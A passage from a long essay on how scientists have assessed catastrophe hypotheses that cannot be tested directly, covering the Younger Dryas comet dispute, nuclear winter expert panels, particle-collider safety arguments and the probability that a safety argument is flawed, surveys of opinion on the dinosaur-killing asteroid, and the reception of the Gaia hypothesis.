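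In 2012, however, Malcolm LeCompte and colleagues found the spheres at three sites and said that Surovell's group had not followed the original procedure. In 2013 Michail Petaev and colleagues found a peak of platinum in Greenland ice from about the right time, but no matching peak of iridium. The platinum is probably the proponents' best evidence, though it doesn't by itself imply a catastrophe.

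Most of the markers also have ordinary causes. Fires make charcoal, and tiny spheres fall from space all the time. Proponents reply that the combination matters. In *Rebuttal of Holliday et al.'s comprehensive Gish gallop*, Sweatman, Powell and colleagues cite "some combination" of diamonds, spheres and platinum at more than 50 sites on five continents. The strength of this evidence depends on how many combinations would have counted. If ten markers each had an independent 10% chance of peaking in a given layer by accident, at least two would peak there about a quarter of the time. By contrast, the layer marking the dinosaurs' extinction contains iridium almost everywhere geologists have found it intact.

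Dating is a bigger problem for the comet than it was for the asteroid. The asteroid's iridium appears exactly where the Cretaceous plankton disappear, so the fossils show that the layer is the same age at different sites. The Younger Dryas has no such change in fossils, so the comet's proponents need other evidence that their layers are all the same age. In 2014 the archaeologist David Meltzer and colleagues checked the dates of 29 sites and found that only three fell at the start of the cold spell (*What Caused the Deep Freeze of the Younger Dryas?*, Archaeology, 2014). The next year, James Kennett and colleagues used a statistical model to argue that the dates of 23 sites were consistent with a single century. But if each date is uncertain by a century or more, the dates could fit either one event or several.

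Sweatman (2024), in *Rejection of Holliday et al.'s comprehensive Gish gallop*, calls such disputes normal differences over interpretation, "and not a reason to claim 'refutation'". He is right that a badly dated site doesn't refute the hypothesis, but such a site doesn't support it either, which matters because proponents cite the number of sites as their main evidence.

In 2016 Vance Holliday, Surovell and Eileen Johnson reported another blind test, in which two laboratories analysed identical sets of samples from Lubbock Lake, an archaeological site in Texas. The laboratories got similar results for magnetic grains, which were less abundant in the supposed impact layer than above or below it. One laboratory found large numbers of spheres and diamonds, but in a sample less than 11,500 years old, at least 1,300 years too young for the supposed impact. The test covered only one site, so it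 can't rule out an impact, but it suggests that the markers can occur without one.

In 2018, scientists raised hopes of a crater that would support the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis when they announced that they had found one under Greenland's Hiawatha glacier and could not rule out a very recent date. *Age of Greenland Crater Deals Blow to Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis* (Boslough, 2022) reports that the crater is 58 million years old. The hypothesis doesn't need a crater, because a comet can explode in the air. That makes it harder to refute, but also gives proponents less evidence to look for.

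Holliday and colleagues (2023) reviewed all this at length in *Comprehensive refutation of the Younger Dryas Impact Hypothesis (YDIH)*. They found flawed methods, omitted evidence and observations that others could not reproduce. They found no sign that human populations had fallen or that a catastrophe had killed off the large animals. Sweatman and colleagues replied, and *Rebuttal of Sweatman, Powell, and West's “Rejection* (2024) answered them. In 2026 Moore, Powell and colleagues, in *Holliday et al. (2023)*, accused the critics of repeatedly misdescribing the studies they had reviewed. The exchange has produced very few new measurements that both sides accept.

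Journals have retracted some of the newer evidence. One paper had reported shocked quartz, a marker that helped establish the dinosaur impact, at three Clovis-age sites. According to Universe Today's *New Evidence Says An Exploding Comet Wiped Out The Clovis Culture*, the journal retracted it over concerns that included "the age model underpinning the results". So even if the quartz is genuine, the paper can no longer tie it to the start of the Younger Dryas. The Debrief's *Scientists Uncover New Evidence Supporting Controversial Theory That a Comet Impacted Earth* now carries a note that a study of possible comet debris from the ocean floor was retracted on 11 February 2026. In 2025 Scientific Reports also retracted a paper by members of the same research network on a supposed airburst over the ancient city of Tell el-Hammam. That paper concerned a much later event, but *Younger Dryas impact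 hypothesis* says it contained manipulated data, which is a reason for outside laboratories to repeat the network's other work.

Proponents of the impact hypothesis continue to publish. *The cause of the Younger Dryas (YD) cooling event*, by Kennett, Mayewski and Kurbatov, lists a 2026 paper on platinum-group metals, shocked quartz and diamonds. In April 2026 a team at Texas A&M University argued in Science Advances that volcanic eruptions had triggered the cold, though they could not explain why it lasted so long. According to Whalen, they noted that the platinum peaks come slightly before the cooling and took this as a sign that the two were unrelated. The order alone does not count against an impact, since a cause should come before its effect. A long gap would, because dust from an impact would have cooled the ground within months.

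## Expert panels and dangers that cannot be tested

Geologists who disagree about a comet can take more sediment samples, but nobody can do the same for nuclear winter. According to the American Institute of Physics, Carl Sagan called damage to the atmosphere an experiment that people could perform "once, at most". Governments that want an answer before any war have usually asked a panel of experts.

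A panel seldom makes new observations, but it can bring together specialists in bombs, fires, clouds and crops, who may notice gaps between their subjects. It can also tell officials which numbers the specialists agree on.

### The panel that overlooked smoke

In 1975 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences considered the effects of a nuclear war of about 10,000 megatons. Its report, the National Research Council's *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations*, concentrated on countries far from the explosions. The committee worried most about ozone, because nitrogen oxides from the fireballs might destroy about half of the ozone layer. It compared the dust from a war with that from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa and expected slight cooling at most, but said it could not rule out "climatic changes of a more dramatic nature".

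The comparison with volcanoes was reasonable for dust, but it didn't account for burning cities. The National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, a history that a later committee appended to its report, says that assessments before 1982 considered fire only for the damage it did on the ground. Military planning may help explain this. Strategists had debated whether to plan around blast or fire, and chose blast because every explosion was certain to produce it.

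The 1975 committee overlooked smoke, although people had known for decades that smoke from forest fires could dim the sun thousands of kilometres away. Robert Ayres had included fires in a broad study of nuclear war in 1965 and thought very severe effects were possible, but he lacked the data to make a convincing case. The committee was right to say that it might be wrong about the climate, but its warning was too general to give anyone a reason to study smoke.

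### Two larger studies

The next panel also began with a question about dust. In March 1981 William Moran, a retired vice admiral, noticed that a nuclear war might darken the sky much as the Alvarezes' asteroid had. The Academy's research council held two meetings on the subject. At the second, in April 1982, Richard Turco presented his calculations about dust, and he and Eric Jones of Los Alamos described Paul Crutzen and John Birks's still unpublished work on smoke. The panel saw at once that the smoke work was important and recommended a full study. This meeting may have been the most useful thing any of the panels did, because it presented research on asteroids, dust and forest fires to the same people.

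The Department of Defense requested and paid for the full study, the National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985). Its 18 authors included Turco, Brian Toon and Birks, as well as Moran and another retired admiral. They estimated that a 6,500-megaton war would produce 180 million tonnes of smoke and a cooling of 10 to 20 degrees, with the coldest days 10 to 25 days after the war. Their smoke estimates ranged from 20 to 650 million tonnes across all scenarios. Frank Press, the council's chairman, wrote in the foreword that much of the basic information "simply does not exist" and called the report an "interim statement".

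Meanwhile the International Council of Scientific Unions had given the same question to its environmental committee, SCOPE. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries worked on it for three years. Their first volume, *Physical and Atmospheric Effects*, deliberately looked for a "middle ground" between best and worst cases. It found that a war fought between spring and early autumn could cool the land under dense smoke by 20 to 40 degrees within days, but that after a war in winter, the weather in many places might be hard to tell from an ordinary severe winter.

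SCOPE assumed that rain would remove 30–50% of the smoke on the first day, and acknowledged that this was a major uncertainty in every assessment then available.

| Assessment | War considered | Smoke | Effect on temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Academy, 1975 | About 10,000 megatons | Not estimated | Probably no more than after Krakatoa |
| US Academy, 1985 | 6,500 megatons | 180 million tonnes | 10–20°C colder |
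| SCOPE, 1985–86 | About 6,000 megatons | 50–150 million tonnes after the first day's rain | 20–40°C colder under dense smoke, outside winter |
| US Academies, 2025 | 2,000, 400, 150 or 1 warheads | Not estimated | Not estimated |

Some people thought SCOPE had ended the argument. In a letter to The Scientist, Thomas Malone wrote that SCOPE had "resolved" the scientific issue in 1985, and that the United Nations had resolved the political one in 1988 by accepting a further report without dissent.

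But the agreement between the two panels is weaker evidence than 300 participants would suggest, because the panels shared people, climate models and a small stock of measurements from much smaller fires. Turco sat on the American committee and also helped write SCOPE's first volume. Its five other authors included Crutzen, Michael MacCracken of Livermore, and Turco's co-author Thomas Ackerman. All four had already worked on the hypothesis. They were obvious people to ask, and MacCracken's group had found fault with Turco's early figures. Neither panel could say whether smoke from a burning city would rise above the rain, and researchers were arguing about this again in 2018.

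### Four wars and no forecast

The US Congress asked for a new assessment in its defence act for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. Committee members with security clearances first examined how modellers estimate the smoke and dust. The full committee then reviewed every step from explosions to famine, except radioactive fallout, which Congress had excluded. It heard from Alan Robock and Toon, and from Jon Reisner, whose simulations had contradicted theirs.

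The committee described four wars for future modellers to use:

- **2,000 warheads:** a large exchange between major nuclear powers.
- **400 warheads:** a moderate exchange of the same kind.
- **150 warheads:** a war between regional powers.
- **1 warhead:** a single explosion.

The committee assumed that a country would use about half of its stockpile, whereas some earlier studies had assumed all of it, and expected most targets to lie outside cities. Both assumptions imply less smoke. But the committee did no modelling and did not estimate the smoke or cooling from any of the four wars. Its report explains why scientists disagree about whether 150 warheads would chill the planet, but not how likely that outcome is.

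This was partly because Congress had mostly asked for a review of existing tools. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, adds that the committee largely avoided saying which of the rival studies deserved more trust. That kept the report uncontroversial, but a panel that has spent years on the evidence is better placed to estimate a rough probability than the officials who will read its report.

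The committee considered the climate's response relatively well understood. It saw much more uncertainty about fires and their emissions, ecosystems, the choices leaders would make in a war, and how societies would cope afterwards. The National Academies did not use this to rank research priorities, though they called their list of recommendations "daunting". In that list, the committee wrote that past studies had found little difference between seasons. This is hard to reconcile with SCOPE's mild winter result or with the simulations of the 1980s, in which smoke cooled the land far more in July than in January.

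Its main proposal was a series of model intercomparison projects, in which several groups run different models on the same inputs. Climate scientists have done this for decades. For nuclear war, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Military experts agree on a set of plausible wars.
2. Fire researchers estimate what would burn and how much soot it would give off, with upper and lower limits.
3. Other groups all take those limits and calculate how high the smoke would rise.
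4. Climate modellers take the resulting range of smoke, and crop modellers take the resulting range of weather.

Giving every model the same inputs at each stage shows which disagreements come from the models and which come from the inputs. Reisner's group had done a small version of this in 2018, when it ran the climate model with its opponents' soot estimates and got results much like theirs. The method can't expose an error that all the models share, such as a wrong assumption about how rubble burns. Only measurements of real fires would reveal that.

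Ross instead attributes the long dispute to who employs the scientists. He argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from a large arsenal, have played them down. He is partly right, but the division is less neat than he suggests. Livermore's internal study of 1983 broadly agreed with Turco's, and its 2020 simulations produced more cooling than those from Los Alamos, the other weapons laboratory in the dispute. The Pentagon also paid for the 1985 panel, which did not dismiss the danger. A scientist's employer is a reason to check the assumptions about fuel, but once they have been checked, there is no need to judge the work by the employer.

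A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war. Ross says it will be the UN's first such study since 1988.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Physicists had faced a more extreme version of this problem before they built an atomic bomb. Early in the Manhattan Project, as Scouras and colleagues recount, Edward Teller worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction would spread around the planet.

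Teller's colleagues compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the full argument in 1946, a year after the first test. They concluded that a runaway reaction was unlikely at any temperature, but recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

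They were right, and it helped that they only had to show that the losses exceeded the largest plausible gains, not predict in detail what an explosion would do.

Bomb designers at Los Alamos also predicted that the Castle Bravo test of 1954 would yield between 4 and 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the theory but had left out the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands more than 150 kilometres away, as well as a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers made this mistake even though they were skilled, worked in a well-developed science and knew that lives depended on the answer.

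### The colliders

Particle colliders smash tiny pieces of matter together at nearly the speed of light. Before two of them started up, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, people raised three ways in which a collision might destroy the Earth:

- It might tip empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light.
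- It might make a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself.
- It might make a black hole that swallows the planet.

The usual reply is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon and the stars for billions of years without destroying them, often with more energy than any collider can reach.

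The argument is good but has a gap. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would fly off at high speed, while one made in a head-on collision might stay and do damage. In 1999, Arnon Dar and colleagues addressed this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets produced there would slow down, end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode. The team used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate a risk below 2 in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

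In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a different gap in the safety argument. As with Gaia, people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and calculated an upper limit on the risk of less than one in a trillion a year. By then RHIC had been running for five years, with the earlier argument as the case for its safety.

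Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano (2008) gave three arguments that a black hole made by the LHC would not be dangerous. Several theories predict that it would evaporate immediately. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or black holes like it would already have destroyed the dense old stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this design because each later argument still applies if the one before it fails. If three arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong only one time in a million.

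Giddings and Mangano published no probability. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, speaking at Oxford, mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low for any human argument to justify.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this complaint into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that finds a one in a billion risk has estimated P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe *if* its argument is sound. The probability that people actually care about is:

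P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Dar's argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 3 in 1,000.

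"Probing the Improbable" divides possible errors into three kinds. The calculation can be wrong, as when engineers lost a Mars probe because one program used imperial units and another metric. The model can leave out something important, as when the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb overlooked the contribution of lithium-7 to the explosion. Or the underlying theory can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was producing more heat. The 1975 panel's neglect of smoke was an error of the second kind, so checking its arithmetic more carefully would not have helped.

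The formula also works on alarming arguments. Suppose someone argues that a disaster is 90% likely, the argument has only an even chance of being sound, and without it you would put the risk at 1%. Then:

P(X) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.455

The 90% falls to about 46%, which is still frightening. Doubt about an argument pulls an estimate back towards whatever you would have believed without the argument, whether that is higher or lower. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of a forecaster whose model puts the odds of a candidate winning at almost a billion to one in favour. If the model is broken, the estimate returns to 50–50. The chance of winning a lottery with a billion tickets needs no such correction, because one in a billion was already the sensible starting point.

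The total therefore depends heavily on P(X|not A), which the formula does not supply. If a flawed collider argument left a one in a billion chance of disaster instead of one in 1,000, the total would be very close to the reported figure. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea what value to use. They calculate that if society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and its safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They call it "overly bold" to assume this without a further argument.

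The best example Ord and colleagues give suggests that it is reasonable to assign a low probability to disaster even if a safety argument is flawed. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw in the safety case for RHIC, and correcting it lowered the upper limit on the risk. Most mistakes in a proof that something is safe don't make it dangerous, particularly when the danger requires several unlikely physical hypotheses to be true together. But Ord and colleagues are right that a safety panel should state and defend its estimate of this probability. The LHC's uneventful years can't replace that estimate, because they would most likely have been uneventful whether the annual risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

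They also apply the formula to their own argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their whole approach is mistaken and a reported risk of one in a billion needs no correction, and a 10% chance that the true risk is one in a million. The estimate still rises to about one in 10 million.

They advise having other people repeat the calculation, looking for independent arguments, and setting up one team to assess the risk and another to argue that the danger is real. In 1975, a team of the second kind might have asked what else besides dust a nuclear war would put into the air.

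### Two ideas of caution

In 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were investigating whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would work and taking precautions. The historian Lawrence Badash, quoted by the American Institute of Physics, remarks that Fermi was thinking about a scientific phenomenon and Szilard about its political consequences.

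Both were sensible, because they were guarding against different mistakes. Scientists who accept claims too easily fill textbooks with errors, so it makes sense for them to demand strong evidence before believing that chain reactions or nuclear winters are real. Someone deciding on a precaution has to compare its cost with the loss it might prevent. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking, on average, when the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. A food reserve that costs $10 billion and would prevent $10 trillion of harm is worth having if the chance of needing it is above 0.1%, although a probability of 0.1% is too low to justify believing a hypothesis.

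*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about AI, turns this into a principle: the greater the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. The obvious objection is that anyone could then block anything by inventing a large enough disaster. The paper's answer is that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This is a fair answer only if those probabilities come from arguments that deserve some trust, and the formula applies to them as well. Ord and colleagues discuss the extreme case of dropping a pencil, which might conceivably destroy the world. Since no known mechanism links the two, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two fears cancel out.

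Which assumption is cautious also depends on the decision. Congress ordered the Department of Defense to assess nuclear winter, and the department replied in 1985 that the possibility only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war. But it strongly disagreed with people who thought America could relax its own deterrent because fear of the cold would deter Soviet leaders. The department had an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound. A ministry deciding whether to store grain should allow for a nuclear winter, but a general relying on one to deter the enemy should allow for the chance that it wouldn't happen or that the enemy doesn't believe in it.

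## Surveys and histories of how the hypotheses were received

Panels report what a few chosen experts can agree on. Surveys can reach a whole profession, including people who would not be invited onto a panel, and histories can trace opinion over decades. Both help to show how far scientists' acceptance of a hypothesis followed the evidence for it.

### Asking 627 scientists about the asteroid

In 1984, four years after the Alvarez paper, Antoni Hoffman and Matthew Nitecki surveyed scientists in several countries about the asteroid hypothesis, and they published the results in *Geology* in 1985. Brysse (2003) reworked their figures in *‘Off-Limits to No One’?*, a thesis on how palaeontologists received the hypothesis.

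The survey covered 172 subscribers to the journal Paleobiology (about two-thirds of them palaeontologists), 118 British palaeontologists, 113 German palaeontologists, 82 American geophysicists, 122 Polish geoscientists and 20 Soviet geoscientists. The last column of the table is Brysse's totals minus her figures for the first three groups.

| Answer | All 627 | Palaeontologists and subscribers (403) | Geophysicists and other geoscientists (224) |
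| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An impact caused the mass extinction | 16% | 14% | 21% |
| There was an impact, but other factors caused the extinction | 31% | 32% | 30% |
| There was no impact | 21% | 20% | 22% |
| There was no mass extinction | 10% | 12% | 7% |
| None of these | 22% | 23% | 20% |

Fewer than half of those surveyed accepted that there had been an impact, and only about one in six blamed it for the extinction. The two broad groups, physicists and palaeontologists, gave fairly similar answers, although people often describe the dispute as one between them.

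Larger differences appear within the groups. American geophysicists most often answered that an impact had caused the extinction, while British palaeontologists and Paleobiology subscribers most often chose an impact plus other causes. Among all the geoscientists, votes for "other factors" outnumbered votes for "an impact caused it" by about 68 to 48, so the Polish and Soviet scientists must have leaned clearly towards other factors. Country therefore seems to have mattered as well as discipline. The survey can't properly separate the two, because it had no comparison group such as British geophysicists to set against the American ones.

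Even the survey's main figure depends on which respondents are counted. In a later book on the debate, James Powell reported that 24% in the same survey blamed the impact. Brysse could not reproduce this figure and suggests that Powell may have left out people who chose none of the four answers. Leaving them out raises her figure from 16% to 21%, which accounts for most of the difference.

Later surveys were smaller:

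| Survey | Who answered | Accepted an impact | Blamed it for the extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malcolm Browne, New York Times, 1985 | 118 of 300 people at a meeting of vertebrate palaeontologists | 47% | 4% |
| Cyril Galvin, 1996 | 12 palaeontologists at scientific meetings in Washington | All 12 | 6 or 3, depending on the question |
| Brysse, 2002–03 | 25 members of a palaeontology mailing list | At least 23 | 5 as the only cause, 18 in combination with gradual causes |

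Galvin first asked whether the impact had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs, and six of the 12 palaeontologists said yes. He then asked them to complete a sentence saying that dinosaurs went extinct because of impacts, volcanism or something else. Only three chose impacts, and seven left it blank. Brysse thinks the second wording seemed to demand a single cause.

Belief in the impact itself followed the evidence quite well. About half of those surveyed accepted it in 1984 and 1985, and all of Galvin's palaeontologists did in 1996, after geologists had identified the crater. Opinion about the cause of the extinction changed more slowly, partly with good reason, since a crater shows that something hit the Earth but not what killed the dinosaurs, whose fossils are scarce. In 1981 the palaeontologist William Clemens and his colleagues pointed out that the best dating could place the extinctions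 on land and at sea only within the same 500,000 years.

Some of the palaeontologists' objections also improved the hypothesis. They had argued that several years of darkness would have killed far more species than the fossils showed. At a conference in Snowbird, Utah, in 1981, Brian Toon calculated that the dust would have blocked the sun for several months, and the Alvarez team adopted the shorter figure.

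Other responses depended more on which side a scientist was on. Glen (1994), in *Science observed*, found that scientists' choice of extinction hypothesis predicted the standards they applied to evidence better than anything else, including their discipline. Clemens may be an example. In 1983 he reported that mammals in Montana had held steady or diversified until some lineages vanished abruptly, apparently at the same time as the dinosaurs. He still favoured several earthly causes, because he thought the pattern of survivors was too complicated for a single cause to explain. Brysse says that many supporters of the impact hypothesis assumed that proving the impact had happened also proved that it had caused the extinction.

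Glen's finding is a warning for anyone who follows Laudan and tries to work on an idea without believing it. But the scientists Glen described had embraced a hypothesis, not merely agreed to test one, so his finding doesn't show that working without belief is impossible.

### What a head count is worth

A vote in 1984 would have rejected what is now the textbook explanation. By the thirtieth anniversary of the Alvarez paper, most scientists accepted that explanation, according to Earth Magazine's *Do impacts trigger extinctions?*. The majority in 1984 had reason to doubt it, since geologists had not yet confirmed a crater of the right age and the first report of shocked quartz appeared only that year. A survey can measure only how convincing scientists find the evidence available at the time.

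Hoffman and Nitecki also let respondents say only whether they accepted the hypothesis. Replies about whether it deserved more testing might have better predicted what happened next.

Another problem is that some people don't answer surveys. At Browne's meeting, 182 of the 300 people present did not take part, and 18 of those who did left the main question unanswered. Brysse cites several authors who say that opponents of the impact hypothesis had trouble publishing papers, winning grants and even getting jobs. If so, some of them may have kept quiet. But people also skip surveys because they are busy or don't know the answer, and the reason can't be determined from the survey results.

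### Gaia and its two audiences

No comparable survey exists for Gaia, so the evidence of its reception is what people wrote about it. *James Lovelock* (2000), a profile in Prospect, reports that few people outside planetary science had heard of the hypothesis until Lovelock's popular book came out in 1979, and that "only then did the trouble begin". The microbiologist John Postgate called Gaia "pseudo-scientific myth-making". A 2014 Taipei Times review of *The Gaia Hypothesis*, a history by the philosopher Michael Ruse, quotes Postgate's complaint that he suffered "a nasty twitch, a feeling of unreality" whenever the media asked him to take Gaia seriously again.

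The public liked Gaia much better than scientists did. The publisher's summary of Ruse's book mentions Gaia church services, Gaia gardening, Gaia herbs and Gaia retreats. Ruse explains the different reactions through a history of ideas about nature that goes back to Plato. He thinks these ideas split during the nineteenth century, and that what people thought of Gaia depended on which side of the split they were on.

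This popularity did Gaia some harm. Ruse writes that its following in the New Age movement repelled many critics in the 1980s and 1990s, and by 2000 Lovelock was encouraging people to say "geophysiology" instead. Arthur and Wilkinson reply that foolish admirers don't discredit a theory, since quantum mechanics has them too. They are right, but biologists also objected that Lovelock had written as if life regulated the planet on purpose, and he admitted that their criticism had some validity.

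Sébastien Dutreuil, a philosopher and historian of science, criticised Ruse's book in 2014 for treating Gaia mainly as an episode in biology. Arthur and Wilkinson agree with him that Lovelock's main scientific audience was atmospheric scientists, geologists, chemists and ecologists. Biologists were not very interested in why the Earth stays habitable, and some barely mentioned Gaia. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave it one paragraph in a 1,400-page book on evolution. William Hamilton, a leading evolutionary biologist, was an exception, and in 1998 he and Timothy Lenton suggested that algae might benefit from seeding clouds because the resulting winds would carry their spores to new places.

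Earth scientists also had reason to listen to Lovelock. He had invented a detector that could measure a few parts per trillion of industrial chemicals called CFCs, and in 1971 he found them in the Antarctic. According to Prospect, people denounced his measurements as bogus for several years. The measurements were correct, and Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina built on them to work out that CFCs could destroy ozone. A record like that is a good reason to hear someone out, but a weaker reason to believe their next idea. Lovelock had misjudged the danger of CFCs, writing in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

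### The same questions under another name

Scientists now study much of what interested Lovelock in Earth system science, which treats air, water, rock and life as one interacting system. Lovelock said the field had tacitly absorbed Gaia, and he and Margulis later argued that Earth system science was just a more palatable name for Gaia. Arthur and Wilkinson say many people in the field are only vaguely aware of Gaia.

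Dutreuil's own book, *Gaïa, terre vivante* (2024), gives a more complicated history. According to Jérémy Rollin's review, Dutreuil found scientists using Gaian concepts without naming Gaia. But Dutreuil also found that Lovelock was not alone in bringing life into models of the Earth. Researchers on the cycles of carbon, nitrogen and other elements were doing so in the 1970s, and large research programmes later supported their work. When a paper doesn't mention Gaia, it is therefore hard to tell whether the idea came from Lovelock without credit or from somewhere else.

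Either way, scientists mostly stopped using the name Gaia for the claims that passed their tests and kept using it for those still in dispute. This is partly why Toby Tyrrell and David Wilkinson could agree on so many of the facts and still disagree about whether Gaia was right.

Dutreuil thinks the word "hypothesis" itself caused confusion. In his view, Gaia is a new account of what exists, in which "life" means the whole living system, whereas biologists apply the word to individual organisms that reproduce and evolve. This reading fits Gaia as a general outlook, but not the proposal about plankton and clouds, which Lovelock and his colleagues put forward as a testable mechanism and others tested. Rollin adds that Dutreuil has worked with Lenton, one of Lovelock's former students, and that Dutreuil says little about how this may have shaped his account.

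### Four events in 1983

Brian Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter: science and politics*, sets out the order in which nuclear winter became public:

- **April:** Scientists reviewed the study by Turco, Sagan and their colleagues at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts.
- **30 October:** Sagan described the results in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement with a circulation of 30 million.
- **31 October:** A conference opened in Washington for officials, teachers, business executives and others, with a television link to scientists in Moscow.
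- **23 December:** Science published the study, along with a paper by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 others on what the cold would do to living things.

Other experts had examined the work before the public heard of it, but most scientists had to wait nearly eight weeks after the Parade article to read the full paper.

The early comments did some good. Michael MacCracken of Livermore told Martin that the draft had assumed a war of 10,000 megatons. After receiving comments, Turco's team corrected a factor-of-two error in the density of the smoke and reduced the war to 5,000 megatons. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted effects of the baseline war stayed the same. Someone who suspected the team of working backwards from its answer could cite this as evidence, but the team did correct a substantial error before publication.

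Ehrlich's group used the 10,000-megaton war as its main case. Martin points out that they raised the possibility of human extinction in their summary and conclusion but discussed it nowhere else in the paper. They didn't consider obvious counterexamples such as Tasmania, a southern island with plenty of hydroelectric power and sheep.

The organisers of the Washington conference wanted it to cover science, not policy. When the campaigner Ralph Nader asked whether a country that struck first would be inviting its own destruction, Sagan said this was a policy question. When pressed, he answered that if "Nation A" made an effective first strike on "Nation B", there was an excellent chance that Nation A had "thereby committed suicide". Martin reasonably doubts that leaving out the countries' names kept the answer scientific.

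### Who was being political?

In The National Interest in 1986, Russell Seitz, an associate of Harvard's Center for International Affairs, made the harshest case against the publicity for nuclear winter. A version in the Wall Street Journal reached a much larger audience. He said that Sagan's group had sidestepped peer review and advertised "mere conjecture as hard fact". He also quoted well-known scientists who seemed to despise the work.

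Martin wrote to the scientists Seitz had quoted to check the quotations. Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called nuclear winter "humbug". Freeman Dyson did not believe he had said the words attributed to him, and Richard Feynman couldn't remember. Victor Weisskopf, whom Seitz had quoted as calling the science "terrible", said he might have called it "unreliable". Turco's reply to Seitz was no more careful. He dismissed Seitz as a stock investment consultant with no peer-reviewed work as principal author, but Martin found that Seitz had held a Harvard post and did have such work.

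Seitz was wrong if he meant that nobody had reviewed the study. The complaint that advocacy went further than the science supported is stronger against Sagan's "threshold", the number of exploding warheads above which a nuclear winter would follow. Sagan put it at 500 to 2,000 and argued that the world should cut its arsenals below it. Later researchers doubted that a sharp threshold existed.

Martin thought that both camps behaved in much the same way, each claiming to do neutral science and suspecting the other of politics. Supporters of nuclear winter had the better scientific credentials, so they gained by keeping politics out of the discussion, while a few critics gained by bringing it in. Supporters wanted to show that the worst cases were possible, while critics wanted proof of what was likely. Martin noticed that most of the leading figures had taken similar positions in earlier disputes.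 Ehrlich had long warned of environmental disaster, and John Maddox, the editor of Nature, had long criticised such warnings.

Lawrence Badash wrote the fullest history of the nuclear winter debate, *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009). Scouras and colleagues, drawing partly on that book, describe several kinds of doubter. Some thought the models were too immature to guide policy, or that the assumed wars were unrealistic. Others saw nuclear winter as one more horror of nuclear war, which they already considered horrific enough.

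The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway put much more weight on motive. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), they placed the attacks on nuclear winter within a longer campaign by a few politically conservative scientists against research that might lead to regulation or disarmament. This helps to explain why some of the doubt was so forceful, but not why Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had done important early work on nuclear winter, lowered their estimates when their models improved. A motive is also a good reason to check someone's work, but it can't show that the work is mistaken. Fred Singer, one of the scientists in the book, was broadly right about the smoke from Kuwait when Sagan was wrong.

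The same applies to Ross, who sees a division between universities and weapons laboratories. He says Edward Teller, Livermore's best-known physicist, called Sagan a "propagandizer" and stressed uncertainty but did not directly deny that a war might cool the climate. Ross also complains that scientists at the weapons laboratories don't collaborate with university researchers and call them "the nuclear winter community", as though they were a separate group. He accepts that criticism of the university researchers' findings can be justified.

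Teller's doubts appeared in Nature in 1984, but the full text of Livermore's own 1983 study, which supported Turco's, was not public until 2024. What the public heard may have depended more on where scientists worked than on what the models calculated.

### Attention and arms control

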